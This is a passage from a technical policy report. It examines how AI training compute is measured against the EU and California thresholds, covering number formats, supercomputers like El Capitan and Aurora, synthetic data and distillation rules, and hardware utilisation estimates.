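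The number of H100s a chip is equivalent to depends on the number format. NVIDIA's B200 is equivalent to 2.3 H100s in BF16 and about 0.55 in FP64. If each chip runs in its fastest format, FP4 for the B200 and FP8 for the H100, the B200 is equivalent to about 4.5 H100s. Frontier's 38,416 chips are equivalent to about 15,000 H100s in BF16 but 55,000 in FP64. A limit in H100-equivalents therefore has to specify a format, just as a limit in FLOP/s does.

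A training total can also be converted into H100-hours. At peak speed the example takes 1.77 million in BF16 and 0.88 million in FP8. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, use a similar unit, the BF16-equivalent FLOP. They divide the operations in each pass by the speed-up that the chosen format gives over BF16:

BF16-equivalent FLOP = 2ND / forward speed-up + 4ND / backward speed-up

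N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With the assumed FP8 speed-up of 1.8, the example comes to 3.5 × 10^24.

Both units measure how much hardware time a run takes. Kim and colleagues use theirs to find the best way to use a fixed budget, and it works well for that. A drawback of using it as a legal measure is that a developer could report a lower total for the same model, trained to the same quality, after each improvement in FP8 software.

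### Runs that mix formats

Hardly any training run uses a single number format. *MOSS* (2025) describes NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, a widely used software library, as running only a model's linear layers in FP8 and everything else in higher-precision formats. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Schultheis and Alistarh trained, training took 39.2 billion operations per token in FP8 and 3.9 billion in BF16.

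A developer who uses the 6 × parameters × tokens formula can ignore this. The difficulty arises with the other method in the Commission's guidelines, which starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. The formula uses only one peak speed per chip, but the peak depends on the number format. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes the BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With the FP8 peak and the same utilisation, the estimate would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so assuming the wrong format is enough to put an estimate outside that margin.

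Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak speed for the format the developer trained in. If a model mixes formats, they would consider only the matrix multiplications, since the other operations are negligible. The calculation is harder when a chip does two jobs at once, such as training one model in FP16 while running another in FP8, because monitoring tools measure how busy the chip is but not which job is keeping it busy. They advise using the peak speed of the shortest format here, and accept that the result may be too high.

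How much too high depends on the mix:

- In the 7-billion-parameter model, 91% of the operations are in FP8. If the chip ran at peak throughout, applying the FP8 peak to the whole run would give 47 billion operations per token instead of 43.1 billion, an overcount of 9%.
- If a chip divides its time equally between BF16 and FP8, the overcount is 33%.
- If it trains in BF16 nearly all the time and only occasionally runs something in FP8, the overcount approaches 100%.

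The advice is therefore harmless for a typical FP8 run but can be badly wrong for a shared machine. Erben and colleagues think such sharing is rare in frontier training. They also prefer overcounting to undercounting, which makes sense for a threshold that only triggers further checks. If the threshold were a cap, a twofold overcount would stop a run at half the compute the cap allows.

A developer who knows how many operations the model needs can easily avoid the problem. Utilisation is those operations divided by what the chips could have done at peak, so the peak cancels out of the formula, and any peak gives the right total if the developer uses the same one in both places. Schultheis and Alistarh calculate utilisation more carefully by working out the shortest possible time for the operations in each format, adding these times and dividing by the time the run actually took.

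Mixing up a chip's peaks for different number formats can cause large errors. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports 88% utilisation for an FP4 run, measured against the chip's BF16 peak. Hu points out that this figure can exceed 100%, because FP4 is faster than BF16. The same run reaches about 22% of the FP4 peak, which is four times as high. Multiplying the 88% by the FP4 peak would give four times the true total.

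### El Capitan under a speed limit

Whether a machine exceeds a speed limit depends entirely on its peak speed, because there is no model from which to count operations. The table compares El Capitan with the two proposed limits, 10^19 FLOP/s (Miotti and colleagues) and 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre).

| Measure of El Capitan's speed | exaFLOP/s | Above 10^19? | Above 10^20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL rating (FP64) | 1.8 | no | no |
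| FP64 peak | 2.8 | no | no |
| APP | 0.8 to 2.5 | no | no |
| TPP ÷ 64 | 11 | just | no |
| CTP, FP8 dense | 37 | yes | no |
| BF16 dense peak | 44 | yes | no |
| FP8 dense peak | 88 | yes | no |
| FP8 sparse peak | 177 | yes | yes |

Erben and colleagues count only operations on non-zero numbers, which rules out the sparse speed, and the US chip rules already require the dense speed. If an agreement also used the dense speed, and specified the fastest format the hardware supports, El Capitan would be over the lower limit and 12% below the higher one.

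Another option is to restrict the hardware. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include controls on a chip's speed and precision. If such a control switched off El Capitan's FP8 circuits, the machine's dense peak would fall to 44 exaFLOP/s, still far above the lower limit. Getting below that limit would also require switching off BF16, which would eliminate most of the machine's use for AI research.

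### Evidence from FP8 training

Counting all operations equally is a good rule only if a low-precision operation contributes about as much to a model as a high-precision one. The evidence mostly supports this for FP8.

*Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) describes training in MXFP8, a version of FP8 in which each small block of numbers shares a scale factor. Models with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, were as accurate as those trained in BF16. This result depended on careful rounding, using a different method from the one recommended in the format's published standard. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* finds benchmark differences of typically one to two points, though its experiments continued the training of existing models.

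Schultheis and Alistarh trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, and its errors closely tracked those of a BF16 run. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model further on school mathematics problems. It solved 36.6% of a test set after FP8 training and 35.7% after BF16 training, a difference within the noise. They caution that low precision often works in short runs and breaks down in longer ones, so the trillion-token result matters more here.

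None of the four exascale machines with accelerators has FP4 circuits, so developers training on them can choose at most between BF16 and FP8. JUPITER supports FP8 but lacks the hardware for scaling small blocks, which NVIDIA introduced in its next generation of chips. It would have to do the scaling in software and lose some speed.

### Evidence from FP4 training

Results in FP4 are clearly worse. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token.

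Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained two models on a trillion tokens each, using NVIDIA's FP4 format but keeping the last 15% of the layers in BF16. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, finished with a loss just under 1.2% higher than its BF16 counterpart's. The larger, with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any token, finished just under 0.81% higher. When they put every layer of the smaller model in FP4, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens and failed. The ranking of their methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can be misleading.

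Hu compared ten FP4 methods for training a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. The final training loss was 0.87% to 6.53% higher than with BF16. The fastest method doubled the speed but had the highest loss. Results on other measures were less consistent. For example, one method had a training loss 2.1% above BF16 but did slightly better than BF16 on separate validation text. Hu ran each method only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

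A gap of 1% sounds marginal, but it is large in terms of compute. A well-known formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 gives a rough conversion:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Only the second and third terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and data. For 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens they add up to 0.35, out of a total loss of 2.04. The 1.2% gap is about 0.025, and a BF16 developer would end up with the same loss after using roughly a third less compute. For the example with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the two terms add up to only 0.17. A 1% gap would then be equivalent to losing about half the compute. (The constants come from different models and data, so these are rough figures.)

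By the same conversion, Hu's best FP4 method loses about a fifth of the compute and the worst loses about four-fifths, so no fixed weight for FP4 could be right for both.

Kim and colleagues expect the gap to persist in larger runs. They trained 375 small models in different combinations of formats and fitted a formula to the results. Earlier formulas treated low precision as a loss of effective parameters or data, which a developer could offset by scaling up. Theirs adds an error that doesn't shrink with scale, partly because parameters keep jumping between neighbouring FP4 values. This error makes up a larger share of the loss in larger runs. They predict that if FP4 is three times as fast as BF16, FP8 becomes the better choice in both passes at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

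If so, developers near the legal thresholds would have little reason to use FP4 for most of their training, and the main weakness of equal counting would rarely matter. But the largest of these models took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, about 1/50,000 of the EU threshold, so the prediction is a long extrapolation, and better FP4 methods could change it.

Equal counting is the best of these rules for BF16 and FP8. TPP weighting would count an FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation, although the two seem to contribute nearly the same amount. For FP4, equal counting overstates what the operations contribute, while TPP's weight of a quarter is too low for the better methods. The CTP formula comes closest for FP4, counting each operation as three-quarters of a BF16 operation, although it was not designed for neural networks.

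## Which of a machine's operations belong to a model

The thresholds count only the operations that went into one model, and nearly all of El Capitan's work is physics, much of it simulating nuclear weapons. At its TOP500 rating of 1.809 exaFLOP/s, the machine would perform about 5.7 × 10^25 operations in a year, nearly six times the EU threshold and more than half of California's. A treaty that capped a machine's total operations at 10^25 a year, whatever their purpose, would require Livermore to shut El Capitan down in early March every year.

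The yearly figure is rough even for physics, because many simulations run closer to El Capitan's HPCG speed, which yields only 5.5 × 10^23 operations in a year. AI training could exceed the figure, because the machine's BF16 peak is 24 times its rating. To find out whether a machine has trained a model above a threshold, someone has to examine its workload and decide which operations belong to which model.

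### What counts under the EU guidelines

The European Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. For the lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, a developer counts only the operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters, but the 10^25 threshold applies to a broader, cumulative total. A recital of the AI Act extends this total to anything a developer does before release in order to make the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the training of any models merged into it.

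Synthetic data is computer-generated data, such as text written by another language model. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the forward passes for all 100.

Compute spent on discarded synthetic data can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. In the earlier example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose one trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and a model of the same size generated them at two operations per parameter per token. If the developer kept one sample in ten, generating the data took 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 7.7 × 10^24. If the developer kept one in thirty, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold, even though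 the model size and the amount of training data are the same.

The Commission lets developers leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
- evaluations and safety tests, which don't improve the model;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what people learn from them;
- the training of "parent" models used in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one;
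- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during its training;
- recomputed activations.

Training software often discards activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, to save memory and then recalculates them for the backward pass. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra work at about a third. A machine could therefore perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations to train a model whose official total is 10^25.

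Distillation leaves the largest gap between the compute used to produce a model and its official total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the parent. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Running the parent over the same tokens takes another 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which seems to count because the exclusion covers only the parent's training. The small model's total is therefore about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent would make the total about five times as high.

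Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* discusses omissions of this kind. When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning, which can use a lot of compute that regulators often don't count. The criticism is fair, but counting everything would create other problems. If ten small models had the same parent, the parent's full 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would count toward each of them. And a developer who uses another company's closed model as a parent usually can't find out how much compute it took to train.

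### A narrower test, and California's wording

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Developers would not have to track minor items in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total.

| Activity | Commission (towards 10^25) | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | in | in |
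| Generating non-public synthetic data | in, with discarded samples | out, if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | out | out |
| Running a parent model during distillation | probably in | in |
| Training the parent model | out | out |
| Training a reward model | out | out, unless the two models train each other |
| Failed experiments | out | out |
| Evaluations | out | out |

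The main disagreement is over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues leave it out of the count because a developer can store it, sell it or use it to train a different model, just as with text written by people. They also point out that the compute per sample depends on how many samples the developer rejects, as in the example above, and that one well-known dataset drew on 17 models, many of them closed. They concede that the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the recital.

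California's SB 53 has much less detail. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or failed experiments. A court could add to the list, since it isn't explicitly exhaustive, but it seems more natural to count only runs that change the model.

California's wording matters to research groups that start from someone else's open model. If a group continued training Llama 3.1 405B, the original 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would apparently count toward the 10^26 threshold, which the group would reach after another 6.2 × 10^25. In the EU, by contrast, a group that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, here about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's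 *General FAQ*.

### Simulations that produce training data

These rules are written as if synthetic data comes from an AI model, but on a scientific supercomputer it more often comes from a simulation. A laboratory might run simulations in FP64 to calculate the properties of a million materials, then train a neural network on the results to predict the properties of new ones. The guidelines don't make clear whether the simulations count toward the network's training compute.

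A regulator who wanted to count the simulation's operations could rely on the Commission's general rule, because the laboratory ran the simulation to create training data and the network got its abilities from that data. The recital does not limit synthetic data generation to neural networks. On this reading, each FP64 operation in the simulation would count in full.

The laboratory could reply that the specific rule on synthetic data covers only "forward passes", meaning runs of a neural network, which a conventional simulation does not involve. The recital also covers only activities intended to enhance the model, which would exclude archived simulations that somebody later used for training. The test that Erben and colleagues propose clearly excludes the simulation, because it neither updates the parameters nor depends on the state of the network. If the laboratory publishes the data,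 as many public laboratories do, the exemption for public data should be enough to exclude the simulation.

The choice can change the total by orders of magnitude. Suppose the laboratory uses all of El Capitan for 30 days of simulation, then trains a network with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of the results. The training takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which El Capitan could perform in less than three minutes at its BF16 peak.

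| Speed of the simulation | Simulation (FLOP) | Simulation ÷ training |
|---|---|---|
| HPL speed, 1.809 exaFLOP/s | 4.7 × 10^24 | about 780 |
| HPCG speed, 0.0174 exaFLOP/s | 4.5 × 10^22 | about 8 |

Even the slow simulation uses far more compute than the training. At HPL speed, a little over two months of simulation would put this small network above 10^25 FLOP. If the developer of the general-purpose model in the 70-billion-parameter example added the results of the same 30 days of simulation to its training data, the model's total would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

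The case for leaving simulations out is stronger. A threshold is useful only if the total indicates what the model can do, and a network trained on alloy simulations that took 10^25 operations to run does not have abilities comparable to those of a language model that took 10^25 operations to train. Counting simulations would also treat identical data differently depending on its origin, since simulating an airflow could add 10^24 operations to the total while measuring the same airflow in a wind tunnel would add none.

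Some important datasets mix measurement and simulation. Many AI weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis in which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts combined decades of observations with its numerical weather model to reconstruct the past state of the atmosphere. The centre ran that model to study weather and climate, and the data is public, so a developer who trains on ERA5 has good grounds for counting none of the compute used to produce it.

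### Simulators inside the training loop

The answer changes if the simulation runs during training and responds to the model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and the training process strengthens those that score well. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so a count limited to the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count both steps because the games depended on how well the program played at the time.

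In AlphaGo Zero, running the neural network took most of the computation needed to choose a move. When a model trains in a physics simulator, the simulator could account for nearly all of the computation. Suppose a network with 10 million parameters learns to control a simulated fusion plasma. The network needs about 8 × 10^7 operations per step, two per parameter to act and six to learn, while a detailed simulator might need 10^12. After a billion steps, the total would be about 8 × 10^16 FLOP without the simulator and 10^21 with it.

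On a literal reading of the second question, the simulator's operations count toward the model's training compute, because the simulator's output depends on what the network has just done. The Commission's general rule also suggests counting them. The same simulation code would therefore count if it ran during training, but not if the laboratory ran it beforehand to build a dataset.

Active learning is harder to classify. A materials network flags the structures for which its predictions are least certain, the laboratory simulates them, and the network trains on the results. Erben and colleagues say to include active learning, since the model's current performance determines the choice of data. But their reason for including such processes is that other models can't easily use the results, and an alloy's calculated properties are just as useful to another network regardless of which network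 chose the alloy. It would make more sense to count the compute used to choose the structures and leave out the simulations.

### Neural networks inside simulations

Scientists also put trained networks into their simulations. A climate model, for example, might use a neural network to estimate the effect of clouds too small for its grid. Running the network does not train it, so a simulation could call it for a year on El Capitan without adding to the network's training compute.

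There are two exceptions. Some researchers train the network while it runs inside the simulation, adjusting each parameter according to how it affects the simulated result. The simulation's equations are then part of every forward and backward pass, so their operations contribute directly to the parameter updates and should count under any of these rules. The second exception is when a developer trains a new model on the simulation's output and keeps that data private. The embedded network's forward passes would then count as synthetic data generation under the Commission's wording, though the physics calculations around them might not.

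### Why the number format does not identify training

Operations can no longer be classified by number format, with FP64 counted as science and everything shorter as AI, because simulations increasingly use short formats too. *Towards Exascale Fully Relativistic Pseudopotential Density Functional Theory Calculations* (Kodali, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of the electrons in magnetic and other complex materials, run on Aurora and Frontier. The largest covered about 80,000 electrons on 800 of Aurora's nodes.

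Most of the method's work is multiplying matrices, in FP32 on Frontier and in TF32 on Aurora. TF32 is a format that AI chips offer, with the range of FP32 but only about three significant digits. The method keeps FP64 for the steps that determine the final accuracy, including calculating how far the current answer is from solving the equations. The lower-precision steps only compute a correction to that answer. As the answer improves, the correction and its rounding errors shrink. The result is as accurate as a full FP64 calculation, and on Aurora the combined improvements halved the total time.

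They also compress the numbers that nodes send one another to between 10 and 16 bits, with a shared scale factor for each group of four, and note that similar formats have become popular for language models. An inspector who saw only a chip's activity could easily mistake this for training. Aurora's HPL-MxP run would be just as misleading, since it was nearly all in BF16 but didn't train a model. To tell training from simulation, an inspector would need to know which program was running.

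### AERIS and the definition of a general-purpose model

The thresholds cover only certain kinds of model, so even a correct compute total doesn't decide whether the law applies. For example, AERIS, developed by Hatanpää and colleagues at Argonne, is a family of weather models with 1.3 to 80 billion parameters, trained on ERA5. Given the current state of the atmosphere, it predicts temperature, wind, pressure, humidity and a few other quantities across the globe, 6 or 24 hours ahead. It can extend its forecasts to 90 days by using its own predictions as input.

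The version with 40 billion parameters ran on 10,080 of Aurora's nodes at a sustained 10.21 exaFLOP/s, processing 50 training samples per second. A full training run uses 3 million samples, which would take 60,000 seconds at that rate, or just under 17 hours. The total would be

10.21 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 60,000 s ≈ 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The formula for language models gives a similar estimate. AERIS divides the globe into 720 × 1,440 points and treats each as a token, so a sample has about 1.04 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the full run comes to 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about a fifth, which is within the 30% error the Commission allows.

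This was a test of speed. The published forecasts come from the 1.3-billion-parameter version, whose training took roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP by the same formula. Hatanpää and colleagues were also working on a 13-billion-parameter version, which they expected to need about 1.5 million node-hours, or a week on an exascale machine. They had measured that version at 5.8 exaFLOP/s on 7,680 nodes. At the same speed per node, 1.5 million node-hours come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40 times the EU's lower figure and 40% of its threshold for systemic risk.

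None of these versions would be a general-purpose model in the EU, because AERIS doesn't generate language or turn text into images or video. The European Commission gives a model of "weather patterns or physical systems" trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model outside the rules. The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a weather model could exceed it without being presumed to pose a systemic risk.

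However, the Commission would normally treat a language model that a laboratory trained on scientific papers as general-purpose if its training compute exceeded 10^23 FLOP, because it generates text. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research before they are placed on the market. But a laboratory that offers its model for download in the EU can't rely on this exclusion, because doing so counts as placing the model on the market.

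Under California's SB 53, a frontier model must first be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Scientists use the term more loosely. Hatanpää and colleagues describe "foundation climate models", which other researchers can adapt to particular forecasting problems. Forecasting hurricanes and forecasting heatwaves are different tasks, but they are hardly the wide range that the law seems to require.

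An international cap might not have such a filter. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 operations, and training the planned version of AERIS would take about four times that many. An agreement with this cap would have to exempt narrow models or stop the run about a quarter of the way through.

Legislators can also choose to cover narrow models. The revoked Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, as Heim and Koessler note. Its general threshold was a thousand times higher. The training run for the 40-billion-parameter AERIS weather model used six times as many operations as the lower threshold, so it would have exceeded that threshold if its data had been mainly biological sequences.

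## Utilisation: from peak speed to achieved speed

Once developers know which operations belong to a model, they can estimate the number from the hardware or from the model and its training data, using the two formulas given earlier.

The hardware formula, in the notation of Erben and colleagues, is

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation.

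Utilisation (U) is the least certain of the four terms. A supercomputer's job records give N and L, and the vendor's datasheet gives H once the number format and clock rate are known, but no datasheet gives U. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, a threefold range. At El Capitan's BF16 peak of 44 exaFLOP/s, one day of training could therefore use between 7.6 × 10^23 and 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

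The range is wide because U has to cover everything that slows a run down. *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) also uses a single efficiency coefficient to account for effects such as slow chips that hold up the others and delays in starting each calculation.

### Four measures called utilisation

Engineers and operators use the word for at least four different things:

- Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations the model needs per second of training, divided by the peak speed of all the chips.
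- Hardware FLOP utilisation also includes recomputed activations, which can raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight.
- The busy share is the percentage of time in which a chip was running any program at all. Common monitoring tools report this one. A chip can show 100% while most of its circuits are idle, or while it waits for data from another chip.
- The assigned share is the percentage of nodes that the scheduler, the software that shares out a supercomputer, has given to somebody's job. It can be above 90% on a popular machine, whatever the jobs are doing.

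Only MFU fits the EU's count, because the Commission lets developers leave out recomputed activations.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has enough detail to show the effect of using the wrong measure. Beam is a mixture-of-experts language model, a network in which only a few of many "experts" process any given token, so only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active for each token. Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Each chip has a dense BF16 peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, so the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time at full speed.

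Pretraining ran at an MFU of 21% in normal operation but averaged 18%, because the system was slow after each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that Reflection AI kept, a share the company calls goodput. Counting six operations per active parameter per token gives a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the table compares with the hardware formula's results for different values of U.

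| Value used for U | U | Result (FLOP) | Result ÷ 3.3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned share | 100% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 |
| Busy share, if chips were busy only during steps the company kept | 77% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 |
| MFU in steady running | 21% | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 |
| Average MFU | 18% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| Average MFU × goodput | 13.9% | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 |

Calculating from the assigned or busy share gives a total for Beam's pretraining of two to three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the pretraining used only about a third of the threshold. Steady-state MFU is the right kind of measure, but it describes how fast the chips work only while training is running. If L is the whole 21.9 days, the total is still 64% too high, so either L has to exclude the time when training wasn't running or U has to include goodput.

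Even the chip count, N, can be ambiguous. Each rack holds 72 chips, but Reflection AI assigned 64 to the main job and kept the other eight as spares for lower-priority work. Counting every installed chip would raise the total by 12.5%.

### Measured training speeds on Frontier

Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, measured the speed of AxoNN, their open-source training software, on Frontier. Each of Frontier's MI250X chips has two dies, and software treats each die as a separate GPU. The researchers increased model size along with the number of dies. At each size they ran ten training steps and averaged the last eight, so these are speed tests, not complete training runs.

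| Dies | Model parameters | Speed (exaFLOP/s) | Share of advertised peak | Share of measured peak | Estimated MFU without recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 billion | 0.040 | 41.1% | 63.3% | 31% |
| 4,096 | 40 billion | 0.296 | 37.6% | 57.9% | 28% |
| 8,192 | 80 billion | 0.571 | 36.3% | 56.0% | 27% |
| 16,384 | 160 billion | 1.020 | 32.4% | 49.9% | 24% |
| 32,768 | 320 billion | 1.381 | 22.0% | 33.8% | 17% |

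Frontier's advertised BF16 peak is 191.5 teraFLOP/s per die. To find a more realistic peak, Singh and colleagues timed a single die multiplying large square matrices, with no other dies to wait for. Its best speed was 125 teraFLOP/s, or 65% of the advertised figure. An NVIDIA A100 reached 90% of its advertised peak in the same test. About a third of Frontier's advertised speed is therefore out of reach even before training introduces further losses.

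As with number formats, each utilisation figure has to be used with the peak speed it was calculated from. Multiplying the advertised peak by the 33.8% for 32,768 dies would overstate the total by more than half.

The published speeds also seem to include recomputation, which was switched on in these tests. Singh and colleagues estimate that 8,192 dies would need 25.5 days to train the 80-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that implies a speed of 0.436 exaFLOP/s, well below the 0.571 they report. At eight operations, which includes recomputation, it implies 0.581, close to the reported speed. The last column of the table corrects for this by taking three-quarters of the share of advertised peak. The same correction lowers the top speed from 1.381 exaFLOP/s to about 1.04.

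The largest test used 43% of Frontier's dies. Utilisation was already falling steeply at that scale, so 17% is probably too high an estimate for this software on the whole machine.

An earlier study shows how much of this depends on scale. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) adapted training software written for NVIDIA chips to Frontier's AMD ones. They reached 38.4% of peak with a model of 22 billion parameters, 36.1% with 175 billion and 32.0% with a trillion. The trillion-parameter model ran as fast per die on 3,072 dies as on 1,024, but 3,072 dies are only 4% of the machine. AxoNN's main advance was in scale. Singh and colleagues say the earlier work on Frontier reached only about 30% of peak, which understates the results for the two smaller models.

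Singh and colleagues also tested Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with the same GH200 chip as JUPITER. Utilisation was 30.6% on 1,024 chips and 23.4% on 6,144, again apparently with recomputation included. These results are useful evidence for JUPITER's utilisation, though JUPITER has a different network and nearly four times as many chips as the larger test used.

### Measured training speeds on Aurora

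AERIS, the Argonne weather model, ran much faster on Aurora than AxoNN did on Frontier. Hatanpää and colleagues timed the complete training loop, including data loading, for four model sizes. They calculated MFU against a peak of about 220 teraFLOP/s per tile (half a chip), close to what the hardware can do at its base clock. Intel's rating at the maximum clock is nearly twice that, and the table shows both.

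| Parameters | Nodes | Speed (exaFLOP/s) | Reported MFU | MFU at maximum clock | Estimated pipeline idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1,920 | 1.1 | 21.6% | 11% | 15% |
| 13 billion | 7,680 | 5.8 | 28.8% | 15% | 24% |
| 40 billion | 10,080 | 10.21 | 38.4% | 20% | 12% |
| 80 billion | 8,320 | 5.27 | 24% | 13% | 32% |

(The idle time comes from a formula explained below.)

The speed in exaFLOP/s is the safest figure to use in a compute estimate, because it doesn't depend on the choice of peak. Multiplying the 38.4% by Intel's maximum would give Aurora nearly 20 exaFLOP/s instead of 10.21. Hatanpää and colleagues also give a "peak" speed of 11.21 exaFLOP/s for the same run, but this leaves out the time the chips spend combining their results and updating the parameters, so using it would overstate the compute of a full run by a tenth.

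AERIS shows how fast Aurora can run a carefully tuned program, but it is not a language model. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues trained language models on Aurora for *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora Super Computer* (2026). Their largest model has 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, and they trained it on 384 to 12,288 tiles. Speed per tile fell by 3% between 384 and 768 tiles and by about 10% above a thousand, then stayed roughly level up to 12,288 tiles, which is just under a tenth of Aurora.

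That 90% is scaling efficiency, which compares speed per tile at two different tile counts. Vooturi and colleagues report no MFU, and it can't be calculated from scaling efficiency alone. A program that ran at 10% of peak on 384 tiles and 9% on 12,288 would have a scaling efficiency of 90%, and so would one that went from 40% to 36%. The result shows that Aurora's network can support a mixture-of-experts model at this scale, but it doesn't help much in estimating U.

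### Utilisation on new AI hardware

Reflection AI trained Beam on the latest AI chips and reached 21% utilisation in steady running. That is a lower percentage than AxoNN's estimated MFU on up to 16,384 dies of Frontier, a national laboratory's supercomputer. Utilisation fell further when the company went on to train the model on longer sequences, to 13.7% at about 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at about 512,000. Part of that drop may come from the company's counting method, which leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. Attention was only about 2% of the work in pretraining, but its share grows with the length of the text.

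Even at 21% utilisation, a GB300 performs about 470 teraFLOP/s of useful work, more than four times the roughly 106 of a whole MI250X in AxoNN's test on 8,192 dies. Utilisation is low partly because a chip with a very high peak speed is harder to keep supplied with data. Beam's design probably matters too, because a mixture-of-experts model does little arithmetic on each token compared with the data the chips have to move.

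These results suggest that the 50% utilisation assumed in the Commission's worked example is high for a scientific machine. Using it for AxoNN's largest test on Frontier would overstate the training compute by a factor of three.

### Why chips run below their peak

Some of the loss occurs inside a single chip. Memory often can't supply numbers as fast as the matrix-multiplying circuits can use them, and some calculations have to wait for the results of others. The order in which the software reads the numbers can also slow the chip. In AxoNN's 320-billion-parameter model, one type of matrix multiplication ran at 6% of Frontier's peak for this reason, while the rest reached 55%. Singh and colleagues made the program try three orders at the start and keep the fastest, which cut the computing time per step from 30.1 seconds to 13.2.

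Most of the other losses start with memory. Training takes about 14 to 16 bytes per parameter, since the chips must store the parameters, the adjustments to them and the optimiser's running averages. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs at least 14 terabytes. One Frontier die has 64 gigabytes, so the model must be split across at least 219 dies, and Dash and colleagues used 512 for each copy. These dies must constantly exchange results.

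There are several ways to split a model, each with its own drawback. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of every layer and combine their results after each one, which requires very fast links. Two dies on the same Frontier chip can exchange about 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, but dies in different nodes can exchange only about 25. Dash and colleagues therefore kept each layer within one node.

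In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, like stations on an assembly line. The software cuts each batch of data into small portions and passes them down the line. Chips at the end are idle until the first portion arrives, and chips at the start are idle while the last portions finish. With p stages and m portions,

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

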